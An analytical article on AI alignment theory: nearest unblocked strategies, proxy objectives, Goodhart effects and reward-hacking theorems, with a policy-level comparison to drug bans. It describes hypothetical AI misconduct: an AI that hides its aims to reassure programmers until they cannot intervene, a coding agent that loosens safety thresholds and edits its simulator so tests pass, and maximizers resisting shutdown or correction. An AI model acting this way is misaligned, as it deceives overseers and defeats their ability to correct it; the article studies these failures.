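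Programmers who patch a system until it behaves are especially exposed to this, because they stop when they can find no more bad plans at the top of the ranking. By then they know their patches cover the current option space, but they know little about whether the patches will cover the next one. They also have reason to expect further failures, because the objective needed patching.

None of this requires deception, but a system that models its programmers could also deceive them. In a fable from the same article, an AI that maximizes smiles finds that it can get them by tickling people, and the programmers alter its goal to stop this. Later it reads Wikipedia and works out that heroin would make people extremely happy by its own definition. It remembers the tickling and predicts that if it tries heroin now, the programmers will edit it again, and its future self will produce far less of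 what it currently counts as happiness. So it does whatever will reassure them and waits until they can't intervene, which Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. Meanwhile, the programmers still expect a good outcome, although the AI already expects one that people would hate.

The legal scholar John Danaher worried that, on this view, no amount of empirical evidence could rule out a treacherous turn. Yudkowsky accepted this for one kind of evidence, the short-term results of the AI's behaviour. A con man who hopes to steal ten billion dollars on Wednesday will hand over five-dollar bills on Tuesday, just as an honest person would, so the bills are not evidence of whether he is honest. A record of the AI's reasoning could be better evidence if it captured the AI first intending to hide something. In the 1,000-plan example, where the system hides nothing, the programmers could also learn a lot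 by testing it on a wider set of imaginary options before it has any real ones.

### Substitute drugs

Arbital notes that people who keep to the letter of the law often behave similarly, though it warns that people are poor analogies for mathematical algorithms. When a profitable practice becomes illegal, they move to a similar one that is only just legal. The trade in new psychoactive substances, drugs that the international conventions do not control, is a well-documented case. The annual survey by the European Union's drugs agency, EUDA (2026), covers 1,050 of them, 50 of which first appeared in Europe in 2025. EUDA's *Understanding Europe’s drug situation in 2026* (2026) describes a "reactive replacement strategy" in which producers evade controls by switching ingredients and selling newer drugs.

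Some substitutes differ very little from the banned drug. After the Netherlands controlled the stimulant 3-MMC, producers turned to 2-MMC, which differs only in the position of one small group of atoms. In the first half of 2024, drug-checking services in ten EU countries found that half of the samples sold as 3-MMC contained 2-MMC instead, according to EUDA's *New psychoactive substances* (2025). The European Commission adopted controls on 2-MMC in January 2026.

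Illicit variants of fentanyl, an opioid, began to appear in the United States in 2013, according to the US Drug Enforcement Administration's factsheet *Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025). Between 2015 and 1 February 2018, the agency placed temporary controls on 17 substances, reacting to each as it turned up. Later that month it banned the whole class, which it defined by chemical structure. The drawback of such a broad ban is that it covers thousands of chemicals, many with unknown effects and unknown medical uses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Scheduling of Controlled Substances*. The US Government Accountability Office's *Synthetic Opioids* found that after the class-wide ban, police encountered fewer of the variants that had not been banned individually, but it did not establish why.

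In Europe, 38 fentanyl variants caused at least eight outbreaks of poisoning and an estimated 285 deaths between 2012 and 2019. EUDA credits controls in the United States, Europe and China with the variants' rapid disappearance. They were replaced by the nitazenes, another family of potent opioids, which are structurally unrelated to fentanyl. Chemists first made nitazenes in the late 1950s as possible painkillers, and *Old Drugs and New Challenges*, a review, suggests that illegal laboratories found them in old research papers. *Detection of Nitazenes (2-Benzylbenzimidazoles)*, a study of deaths in the Australian state of Victoria, also links the rise of opioids outside the fentanyl family to class-wide bans in the United States and China. A broad ban seems to have pushed producers to drugs that are chemically very different but affect users in much the same way.

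The nitazenes are now being replaced in turn. All seven of the new opioids that European countries reported in 2024 were nitazenes. In 2025, by EUDA's count, three of the seven were nitazenes and three were orphines, another family of opioids. China restricted ten nitazenes in 2024 and introduced broad controls on them in July 2025. Between June 2024 and January 2026, five EU countries reported 18 deaths with confirmed exposure to orphines.

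Broad bans have also had successes. After China banned synthetic cannabinoids as a class in 2021, producers brought out a new group called OXIZIDs, which never became widespread. Nearly 30 new drugs from the cathinone family, which includes 3-MMC, appeared in each of 2014 and 2015, compared with seven in 2024 and four in 2025. EUDA attributes part of the general fall in new substances to legal controls. But the quantity of new psychoactive substances that authorities seized or recorded as imports rose from 41.4 tonnes in 2023 to 55.1 tonnes in 2024, mainly because of a few large consignments of cathinones. Some production of the cannabinoids that China banned also appears to have moved to Europe.

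Drug sellers resemble the happiness AI in the ways that matter to Arbital's argument. They want whatever gives customers a similar effect at less legal risk, and there are more candidate chemicals than legislators can name. They understand quite well what the bans are for but evade them anyway. But they are far weaker optimizers than the maximizer in the 1,000-plan example. A new drug costs money to develop, and customers may not like it, so a broad ban can succeed by leaving only expensive or unpopular substitutes. A drug ban can also succeed without being complete, since halving the number of deaths is a great success for public health, whereas a maximizer that finds one gap in 200 will use it every time.

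The parallel with drug bans therefore probably understates how hard it is to forbid bad options one by one when a strong AI's goal conflicts with its makers' values. The parallel is no evidence that an AI would have such a goal. It is also hard to tell whether a ban caused the new drugs that followed, since agencies can count those drugs but not the ones that would have appeared without the ban.

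### Learning from the pattern of patches

An AI might treat a patch as evidence about what people want, rather than as an obstacle, which is how drug sellers treat a ban. Armstrong (2019), in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, proposed replacing the instruction "avoid X" with the information "I am telling you to avoid X". He compares this to the way neural networks learn to tell dogs from cats, by using their training photographs as examples of a wider concept. A network that used the photographs as the complete definition of a dog would classify almost every new dog as a cat. Armstrong would write the AI's goal as *W* + Δ, where *W* is the designers' best attempt to state their values and Δ represents how far off they think it may be.

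Armstrong's example is a robot on a grid that loses one point for every turn before it reaches a flag. With no other rule, it runs over a baby on the way. If its designers add a penalty of 100 points for this, it avoids the baby and smashes vases instead. Armstrong proposes that the robot generalize from objects whose value people have already labelled. It might learn that people care about roughly one in six types of object, and that they care about each of those a tenth as much as they care about a baby. Its expected loss is then 10/6 points for each unfamiliar object it runs over. Its best route crosses two of them, for an expected total of −9 − 10(2/6), or about −12.3.

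The robot can also correct for its designers' overconfidence. Suppose people care about one object in three but first estimate one in twelve. After some breakages they say one in nine, and after being told repeatedly that they underestimate, they settle on one in six. The robot can infer that this is still too low and use one in three instead. The two objects on its old route now carry an expected penalty of 6.7 points, so it switches to a route that crosses only one.

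The method looks promising when applied to the 1,000 plans. Suppose each of the 10 remaining variants scores 10 points, an ordinary plan scores 6, and a plan that people hate should lose 100. An AI that takes this possible loss into account will give up a variant if it thinks there is more than a 4% chance that people would hate it. After seeing bans on 190 similar plans, it should put the chance much higher, even if it doesn't know exactly what people object to.

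The intended rule is harder to infer in the happiness story. Bans on heroin, cocaine and a newly invented drug fit the rule "don't drug people", but they also fit "don't drug people against their will" and "don't do anything that alarms the programmers". More bans of the same kind will not show which rule is meant, and none of the three clearly forbids an AI from quietly altering people's brains to produce more opiates. A cautious AI could avoid every plan forbidden by any rule it considered plausible, though it would also avoid many harmless plans. It would still leave people's brains alone only if one of those rules forbade altering them.

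Wei Dai, another writer on alignment, raised this problem in a comment, asking what would happen if some kind of computation were terrible but the designers had given it a value of zero with no uncertainty. The AI would then have no obvious way to discover the mistake. Armstrong answered that this part of his proposal was still aspirational. He had already acknowledged that the AI would need a model broad enough to contain all human uncertainty about values, and that some of this uncertainty might not fit into any model.

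Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, thought the original problem could return inside the learning process. An AI that learns people's values by modelling their behaviour will favour the model that predicts best, which may be a microscopic description of their bodies with no reference to what they want. Steiner called this a "nearest unblocked model" problem. He suggested scoring models on other criteria as well as prediction, but admitted that nobody had yet defined those criteria well.

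Inferring correctly what the programmers meant does not help if doing what they meant is not part of the AI's goal, as in Bostrom's smile example. Armstrong's robot treats each correction as evidence because its goal is a pointer to what people value. A system that merely maximizes *U* minus a list of penalties has no such pointer and would not acquire one by noticing a pattern in the list, so its makers have to build the pointer in before they start patching. Armstrong's proposal is therefore a way to avoid building such a system, and it does not change the prediction about systems that are built that way.

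Dai also doubted that permanent uncertainty would make a powerful AI safe. Such an AI might spend vast resources on things people could have valued but don't. It might also obstruct people trying to clarify their own values, because they could then want to change its goal or shut it down. If the designers had some separate way to make it accept correction, Dai thought, that method would provide most of the safety. Armstrong replied that he meant the approach to limit the damage from optimizing the wrong goal, and that he was working on other ways to identify people's actual values. He was willing to accept some waste to avoid a likely disaster, especially since he thought extra resources matter less to people the more they already have.

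## The argument that an unbounded optimizer needs complete values

Edge instantiation and nearest unblocked strategies describe where a strong search tends to end up. Getting from there to the necessity claim takes further assumptions about the system's goal and about what people can do once it is running. The full argument has five premises:

1. The system finds options near the maximum of its objective, and its option space is rich.
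2. The objective omits something people value.
3. The omitted thing competes with things the objective includes.
4. Patches do not close the gap.
5. People cannot correct the result afterwards.

If all five premises hold, people permanently lose the thing that the objective omits. A system that satisfies premises 1, 3, 4 and 5 is therefore safe only if premise 2 is false, meaning that its objective omits nothing.

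A world-optimizer nearly meets premise 1 by definition, since nothing limits its effort, though a clumsy one could search forever without getting near the maximum. Premise 2 rests on the complexity of value. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), compare designing an AI to drafting a contract. Both require people to turn what they want into terms that another party can act on, and some of what they want gets lost.

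### A recommender with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, showed mathematically how the first three premises can lead to disaster. They describe the world by *L* attributes that people care about, and assume that people's utility *U* rises with each one. Resources are limited, so a combination of attributes is feasible only if *C*, a function that also rises with each attribute, is at or below zero. A robot receives a proxy that depends on only *J* of the attributes, where *J* < *L*. The robot changes the world gradually and eventually brings the proxy to its highest feasible value, or raises the proxy forever if there is no highest value.

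Their first theorem is that if the world settles into some final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level, for the same reason that *b* fell to zero in the 100-unit example. That minimum might still be tolerable.

The second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. First, for any level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good must be compact, which roughly means that a change carried far enough in any direction ends in a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. Second, some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. If both conditions hold, every incomplete proxy eventually brings utility down to any given level. The first condition is also necessary. Suppose people would always swap two goods one for one, and the total cannot exceed 100. A robot could then push one good to minus a million and the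 other to a million and a hundred, and people would be no worse off. The first condition fails here because people are no worse off however far the robot carries the trade. The condition typically holds when each further unit of a good is worth less to people or takes more resources to produce.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommender system, which ranks posts for its users. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of these four quantities, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose the system starts with 2 units each of revenue and engagement, and 6 each of diversity and well-being.

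| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Spare capacity used up | 3.7 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| All four equal | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Past the best point | 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system does good work for a long time and ends up worse than where it started. The damage stops at 14.1 because the constraint uses squares, so pushing diversity below zero would use up capacity instead of freeing it. The theorem's unlimited losses require attributes that can keep getting worse while still freeing resources. The claim that an unbounded optimizer needs complete values doesn't depend on unlimited losses, since the number of living people can't fall below zero, and reaching zero would be bad enough to support the claim.

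### Omissions that matter and omissions that don't

The model includes only attributes people care about and assumes they all draw on shared resources, so it builds in premise 3. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a related result from five assumptions: quality has many dimensions, evaluation covers finitely many of them, optimization works, resources are finite, and dimensions multiply as parts of a system combine. Under these assumptions, any optimized agent puts too little effort into whatever its evaluation leaves out, regardless of the training method. They also argue that coverage falls towards zero as an agent gets more tools, because the number of things that can go wrong grows with the number of tool combinations. Ten tools form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. But too little effort is a much weaker result than the loss of everything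 omitted, because it includes harmless cases such as an agent that neglects the tone of its emails.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes this point against arguments from misalignment in general. A system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is strictly misaligned, but nobody would infer that it will disempower humanity. That conclusion requires a much more serious kind of misalignment, and an argument that systems will have it. For the same reason, premise 2 has to be about omitting things that people would seriously mind losing.

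*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) raises another objection, that reducing a rich goal to a single score does not by itself prove that a system will exploit the score. For a particular task, one number may rank all the relevant options correctly. This is a good objection for task-limited systems, but it has little force for a world-optimizer, because almost everything people value is relevant to what such a system does.

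Even an objective that omits nothing may be unsafe. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports Neth's criticism that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered only proxies that ignore some attributes entirely. A proxy might instead respond to every attribute, but more crudely than people do. The paper proves that some such proxies are catastrophic too, because they trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. The five premises therefore support completeness as a requirement for safety, but they don't show that it is enough.

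### Proxies that can never mislead

In the recommender example, the proxy and true utility agree until the halfway point, then diverge. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is safe to optimize at every stage. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies (rules for choosing actions) that they rank in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising it can never lower the true reward.

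Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth one point. Suppose the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom. If one set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy, it does so by at least a point. The kitchen can add only one point to the other set, so the other set never has a higher true reward. This proxy is therefore unhackable, even though it is incomplete. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are truly worth two points. As a rough rule, they suggest that designers can leave details out if those details together matter less than any single detail they include.

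The first proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic for certain has a proxy score of 1 and a true value of 1. A policy with a 90% chance of cleaning both the attic and the kitchen and a 10% chance of cleaning nothing has a proxy score of only 0.9, but a true value of 1.8.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. If the option space includes all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), a proxy is unhackable only when it ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does, or when one of the two gives every policy the same score. The proof is easiest to see if the robot can also pick whole policies at random. Mixtures of the best policy and the worst then form a scale from 0 to 1. Any other policy has the same true reward as one point on this scale and the same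 proxy score as one point, possibly a different one. If the points differ, a mixture halfway between them is better than the policy by one measure and worse by the other. So an unhackable proxy must put every policy at the same point as the true reward does, which makes their rankings identical. The result still holds if the options are limited to policies whose proxy score is within some small margin of the best.

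With a finite set of policies, by contrast, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently and doesn't score them all the same. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this second theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) must not all lie on one line. Some such condition is needed because, when there are only two policies and one is truly better, a proxy can only agree with the true ranking, reverse it or score both the same. The paper also proves an impossibility result like the first theorem within a theory that covers both reward hacking and the exploitation of flawed world models, but this theory has no counterpart to the guarantee for finite sets.

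The finite result supports the irrelevance claim because it shows that a system choosing from a restricted list of policies can safely have an incomplete objective. It also supports the necessity claim because that safety depends on the restriction. If the list includes every stochastic policy, no incomplete proxy is safe in this sense, so designers who cannot restrict the options have to get the whole ranking right.

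Both claims get less support than this suggests. A finite set can be enormous. An environment with 100 states and two actions in each has 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, or about 10³⁰, and the theorem covers all of them. The safe proxy may also be nearly as detailed as the true reward. Skalse and colleagues give an example with two states and two actions, which has four deterministic policies. A proxy that simplifies a strict ranking of the four can treat only one pair as equal, and treating three as equal makes it useless. The theorem therefore guarantees that a proxy can leave something out, which is much weaker than the irrelevance claim that complete values hardly matter.

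As for the necessity claim, a random choice was enough to spoil the cleaning robot's proxy, without a more powerful search. A hackable proxy may still lead to a good result. A robot that maximizes this one will clean both the attic and the bedroom, and at worst leave the kitchen dirty. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the general point that we cannot tell from hackability alone whether the policy a system ends up with is beneficial, harmful or catastrophic. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict. It counts a dishwashing proxy as hackable if the proxy gives a low score to a policy that would solve climate change, although a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find such a policy.

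With these cautions, the paper applies the theorem to a robot that is rewarded for a narrow task while its makers care about much more. The task reward and a reward that reflects everything the makers care about will invariably be a hackable pair, so designers seem to need either a reward that encodes broad human values or some alternative to optimizing a reward.

### How much the designers would have to specify

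The thousand-plan example showed how patches can fail against a maximizer, but it assumed that a fixed share of bad plans escapes each ban. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) tried to measure how much information designers would have to supply to make a fixed objective safe. Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective counts outages and checks that the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then modifies the simulator so that the code still passes. The designers can forbid either trick once they know of it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

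They compare two kinds of ignorance. A robot that acts on an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary reward rearranges the world into something people would find almost worthless. They set a safety threshold *V* between these two results and count anything below it as a catastrophe. To stay above the threshold, the objective must contain at least this many bits of information about what people want:

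(1/*p*) × [*V* log₂(*V*/*q*) + (1 − *V*) log₂((1 − *V*)/(1 − *q*))]

Here *q* is the average true value of what an agent achieves by maximizing an unrelated reward, plus half a standard deviation. The expression in square brackets is large when acceptable outcomes are rare. The number *p* is an upper limit on the probability, averaged across environments, that a capable agent can bring about any particular outcome. If *p* is small, the designers need to describe a long list of good outcomes, because an agent given only one would probably be unable to reach it.

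If *V* is 0.5, *q* is 0.001 and *p* is one in a billion, the bracket comes to about 4 bits and the whole bound to about 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes. Nobody could write a list of patches that long by hand, but a training dataset of that size would be ordinary. Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be far higher. They suggest that specifying one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the agent might need millions or billions of outcomes. How strongly the result supports premise 4 depends on which of these figures is more realistic.

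The result also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. With human values it does reveal something, and the patches in Armstrong's proposal were useful because his robot generalized from them. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to outcomes that fall into clusters, with perfect generalization inside a cluster and none between clusters. They argue that the number of clusters to specify could still be huge, but leave other kinds of generalization to later work. A system with a good pointer to people's values would also generalize between clusters, so the theorem is better evidence against lists of patches than against pointers.

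*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a more hopeful result. It proves that when a proxy is repaired using its feedback method, the policy that scores highest on the repaired proxy does at least as well on the true reward as a chosen reference policy. The repaired proxy doesn't have to be complete for this to hold, but how useful the guarantee is depends on having a decent reference policy and reliable feedback.

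Marklund and colleagues also prove a result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, that favours the irrelevance claim. For any amount of information about people's preferences, however small, there is a proxy containing no more than that amount, and a degree of optimization, with which an agent does better than the best policy chosen in ignorance. (The theorem requires that some of the policies that look equally good in ignorance are sometimes better than others.) A poor objective that is disastrous when optimized without restraint can therefore still be useful to a restrained agent.

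### If people can still change the goal

Most of these results concern a fixed objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also studied a version in which the human checks the state of the world at regular intervals and then sends the robot either a new proxy or a signal to switch off.

Regular checks alone can't guarantee that the human avoids a loss. Before the first check, a robot could give up a vast amount of some attribute its proxy omits for a tiny gain in the proxy, so the only way to rule out a loss is to switch the robot off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it never gives up more than its gains require. They recommend a proxy made of the attributes that currently yield the most utility for the resources they use. Close to the starting state, any increase in that proxy is a real improvement, and the human can replace the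 proxy before the robot moves too far. This works only if the robot doesn't change the world much between checks.

The recommender shows why the speed matters. Suppose its designers never change the proxy but check the system each time revenue and engagement have both risen by 1. They see true utility rise from 16 to 18, 19.7 and 20, then fall to 19.5, so they switch the system off. If they check only each time both have risen by 4, they first see 19.5. Because this is clearly better than 16, they let the system continue, and by the next check utility has fallen to 14.1.

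Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also combine checks with a rule that the robot must leave every attribute outside its proxy unchanged. At each interval, the proxy contains only two attributes, the ones that yield the most and the least utility for their resources. Given some assumptions about the shapes of *U* and *C*, the world converges on the best possible state. In the recommender example, the system reaches 5 units of each attribute, although its objective never includes more than two of the four. Premises 1 to 3 hold at every step, yet the result is ideal because premise 5 is false. The designers still hold the complete values, and they have to know which attributes matter most at each point.

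It is unclear whether a powerful system would allow this interaction. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that preserving it is key to their solution, but their model takes the off signal for granted. As the shutdown example and the fable about smiles showed, a maximizer usually has a reason to stop people from switching it off or changing its goal. Cross and colleagues warn that a maximizer might try to get around correction. Wang and Huang conjecture, with only a partial formal analysis, that beyond some level of capability agents switch from gaming their evaluation to damaging it. However, Skalse and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had rigorously shown that the pursuit of power makes even slight errors in a reward potentially catastrophic.

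Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe two aims for research on this problem. The AI could place the same value on its being shut down or modified as people do, or it could at least be indifferent. The first aim comes close to requiring complete values, because an AI can hardly tell when people would want it switched off without knowing a lot about what they want. Indifference requires much less. Suppose an AI expects 100 points if it keeps running, and its makers arrange for it to receive 100 points if they switch it off. It then has no reason to resist being switched off. But it also has no reason to preserve the switch, so it will take the copper from the switch's cable if that would add even 0.01 points to its score.

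So a willingness to accept correction has to withstand the same strong search as every other part of the goal. But it is a much narrower target than everything people value, and there may be a compact way to specify it. Even then, people would have to notice a problem while they could still undo it. The recommender's designers can restore the lost diversity by changing the ranking again, but correcting an optimizer would not bring back an extinct species. Premise 5 is therefore plausible for a maximizer whose makers gave no thought to correction, but unproven for world-optimizers in general.

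### Yudkowsky's other options

Yudkowsky writes on Arbital that the makers of a powerful AI must apparently do at least one of four things. They can give it full coverage of human values, make it a limited optimizer that finds only solutions people would consider ordinary, make it low-impact so that it avoids large effects on anything important, or find some other escape. Complete values are therefore necessary only if none of the other three options is possible for a world-optimizer.

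The definition of a world-optimizer closes the second one, since a system with no limit on its effort is not a limited optimizer. It doesn't obviously close the third, because it concerns how a system pursues its objective, and an objective can include leaving things alone. If the recommender has to keep diversity and well-being at 6, it will stop at 3.7 units each of revenue and engagement however hard it optimizes, with a true utility of 19.5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove more generally that when the omitted attributes cannot change and the proxy weights the others as people do, every increase in the proxy makes people better off.

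They also say it is fundamentally difficult to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. Arbital's low-impact system would have to avoid large effects on everything people value and on a great many things they don't. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody knew a formula that correctly expressed this requirement, and that such a rule would still allow some perverse solutions because they have no large effects.

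Defenders of the necessity claim would greatly weaken it if they said that this system has full coverage because its objective registers everything people value as something not to disturb. A system could then have "complete values" even if its objective didn't specify whether freedom is better than slavery, and it would avoid ending a famine as strongly as it would avoid starting one.

Whether correction counts as another escape depends on what it means for a world-optimizer to have no time limit on its pursuit. If people's ability to stop a system counts as such a limit, no correctable system is a world-optimizer. Premise 5 is then nearly true by definition, but the necessity claim covers only systems that nobody can stop or amend, and developers could choose not to build one. If the definition rules out only limits in the system's own pursuit, a world-optimizer could pursue its present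 goal without restraint and still accept a new one. The necessity claim then depends on whether anyone can make it accept new goals reliably, and neither edge instantiation nor nearest unblocked strategy settles that question.

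## How accurate the values must be

An objective can include everything people care about and still get some of it slightly wrong. How much this matters depends on which options the errors affect, because the option with the highest score rarely has a typical error.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* begins with an auction for an item worth $10 to everyone, where each bidder is as likely to guess $2 too high as $2 too low. No bidder is biased, but the winner probably guessed too high. The optimizer's curse is the same effect in an agent that estimates the value of each of its options and picks the one it rates highest.

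Suppose an agent picks whichever of ten actions has the highest estimated value. Five are each worth $10, and the agent's estimates of them have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of $2. The other five each lose $20, and the errors in those estimates have a standard deviation of $100. All the errors average zero. Arbital says only that the agent is likely to pick a bad action, but the chance can be calculated. The highest estimate for a good action will usually be about $12. Each bad action has about a 63% chance of being estimated below that, so all five are below it only about 10% of the time, and the agent picks a bad action the other 90%. On average it expects to gain about $99 but loses about $17, whereas picking at random would lose $5. With fifty actions of each kind, its chance of picking a good one is less than one in a billion.

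The decision theorists who described the curse also proposed a remedy, in which the agent starts with a belief about how good actions usually are and trusts an estimate less when its likely error is larger. The ten actions have an average value of −$5 and a standard deviation of $15. An agent that knows this will cut an estimate of $99 to about −$3 if the likely error is $100, but will hardly change an estimate of $12 if the likely error is $2. It then chooses a good action nearly every time.

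But the remedy needs accurate information about the errors. If the agent wrongly believes that the standard deviation for just one of the bad actions is $5, it has about a 37% chance of choosing that action. According to Arbital, a search over a very wide range of options is likely to find and magnify any large flaw of this kind.

### Goodhart's curse and its relatives

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For example, IBM once paid programmers by the line of code, which made the number of lines an even worse guide to their productivity. Yudkowsky coined the term "Goodhart's curse" for this law combined with the optimizer's curse. An AI that optimizes a proxy *U* in place of people's true values *V* will tend to choose options where *U* is higher than *V*, because options with very high proxy scores are more likely than others to be ones that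 the proxy overrates. This happens even if the AI has no ill will towards people.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a proxy can fail under optimization. Two of them involve the actions of people or other agents. In causal Goodhart, someone acts on the measure in a way that breaks its link to the goal, as when a teacher changes the grades. In adversarial Goodhart, other agents exploit the measure, as in the story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

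The two types of Goodhart effect that matter most here arise from selection alone. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so a search for a high score also selects for noise. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure. In their simple model the effect is fairly mild, because the chosen options are still better than average, though worse than they look. The ten actions are a harsher case because the noise is greatest where the true value is lowest.

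In extremal Goodhart, the search leaves the region where people observed that the proxy tracks the goal. The proxy may have been a simplification that was accurate only in that region, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. Or the extreme region may work differently, as when smiles are a fair sign of happiness in living people but molecular smiley faces don't indicate any happiness. The argument for complete values relies mainly on extremal Goodhart, because edge instantiation takes a search to options that nobody has observed.

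### When a rough proxy is good enough

Scott Garrabrant pointed out that optimizing a rough proxy can work very well. Suppose the proxy score and the true value are jointly normal with a correlation of only 0.5. An option whose proxy score is five standard deviations above average then has an expected true value 2.5 standard deviations above average, and only about a 1 in 500 chance of a true value below average. Finding such an option takes quite an intense search, since only about one in 3.5 million scores this high. People get only about half the gain they would expect from the score, but they are still much better off than with an ordinary option. Arbital accepts the example and concedes that nobody has yet convincingly stated the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse.

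This result depends heavily on assuming a normal distribution, which makes the relationship between proxy and value the same at the extremes as in the middle and so rules out extremal Goodhart.

A different guarantee needs no assumption about distributions. If the proxy differs from the true value by at most *d* on every option the search can reach, then the option with the highest proxy score is at most 2*d* worse than the truly best option. This is because the proxy can underrate the best option by at most *d* and overrate the chosen one by at most *d*. If *d* is 1 and the best outcome is worth 100, even a perfect optimizer of the proxy achieves at least 98.

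An objective does not have to be exact to be safe, but its errors have to be small on every option available to the system. Designers might be able to check this for a system that can only guide people along corridors. A world-optimizer has far more options than anyone could check, including many that nobody has imagined.

### Heavy and light tails

When errors have no fixed limit, the outcome depends on how quickly large errors become rare. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *X* is the error. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding *x* eventually falls more slowly than any exponential decay as *x* grows. Normal distributions have light tails, while power laws, such as one where the chance falls like 1/*x*³, have heavy tails.

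Suppose *V* and *X* are independent and normal, each with a standard deviation of 1. An option can score 10 because *V* is 10, because *X* is 10, or because each is 5. Two moderately rare values are far more likely here than one extremely rare value, so *V* and *X* usually contribute about equally. An optimizer that keeps raising the score therefore keeps raising the true value, *V*.

Now suppose the error exceeds *x* with probability 1/*x*³ (for *x* above 1). An error above 10 occurs in one option in a thousand, while a true value above 10 occurs in about one in 10²³, so a very high score is almost certainly due to error.

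| Options that score above | Average true value (0 for all options) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 0.03 |

Moderate selection raises the average true value, but strong selection returns it to its starting level. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, and prove that it happens whenever the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, stronger selection raises the average true value without limit.

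They apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models. Developers fit a reward model to people's judgments and then train the language model to score highly on it, with a penalty for departing too far from its original behaviour. If the reward has a heavy tail, the penalty may not help. The model could behave almost exactly as before but, once in a million times, produce an output that scores ten million. This would raise its average score by about 10 points and incur only a tiny penalty, without making its outputs more useful.

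Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests but does not prove that the errors are too. But other researchers have found that optimizing a reward model too hard makes the results worse. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors are not independent of the true value.

Their counterexample shows how much independence matters. True value is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exactly right about every option more than 1 above or below the average, but its errors on the mediocre options in between have a standard deviation of 2. These errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value. Yet a score of 10 is much more likely to come from a mediocre option and a lucky error than from an option really worth 10. As the required score rises, the average true value of the selected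 options tends to 1, although the best options are worth far more. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but options near the top of the mediocre range need the least luck.)

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, suggest a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors. If the proxy and the goal have a correlation of *ρ*, selecting a smaller share of the options than √(1/*ρ*² − 1) can be counterproductive. That limit is roughly the top half at a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% at 0.99. Selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995, and by the same formula, selecting the best one in a million would require a correlation within about one part in two trillion of perfect. In Garrabrant's example, which used normal distributions, selection worked well with a correlation of 0.5.

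Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption of independence in two cases. In the first, the goal and the error are jointly normal, with variances *a* and *b* and covariance *c*. Among options that score above a high threshold *m*, the average value of the goal is then approximately

*m*(*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

With *a* = 4, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, this is 0.8*m*. Among the top options, the correlation between proxy and goal falls towards zero as *m* rises, but the goal keeps improving. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign Goodhart. The formula is negative if *c* is below −*a*, which is possible only if the errors vary more than the goal. The proxy and the goal are then negatively correlated among ordinary options too, so designers would have a good chance of noticing.

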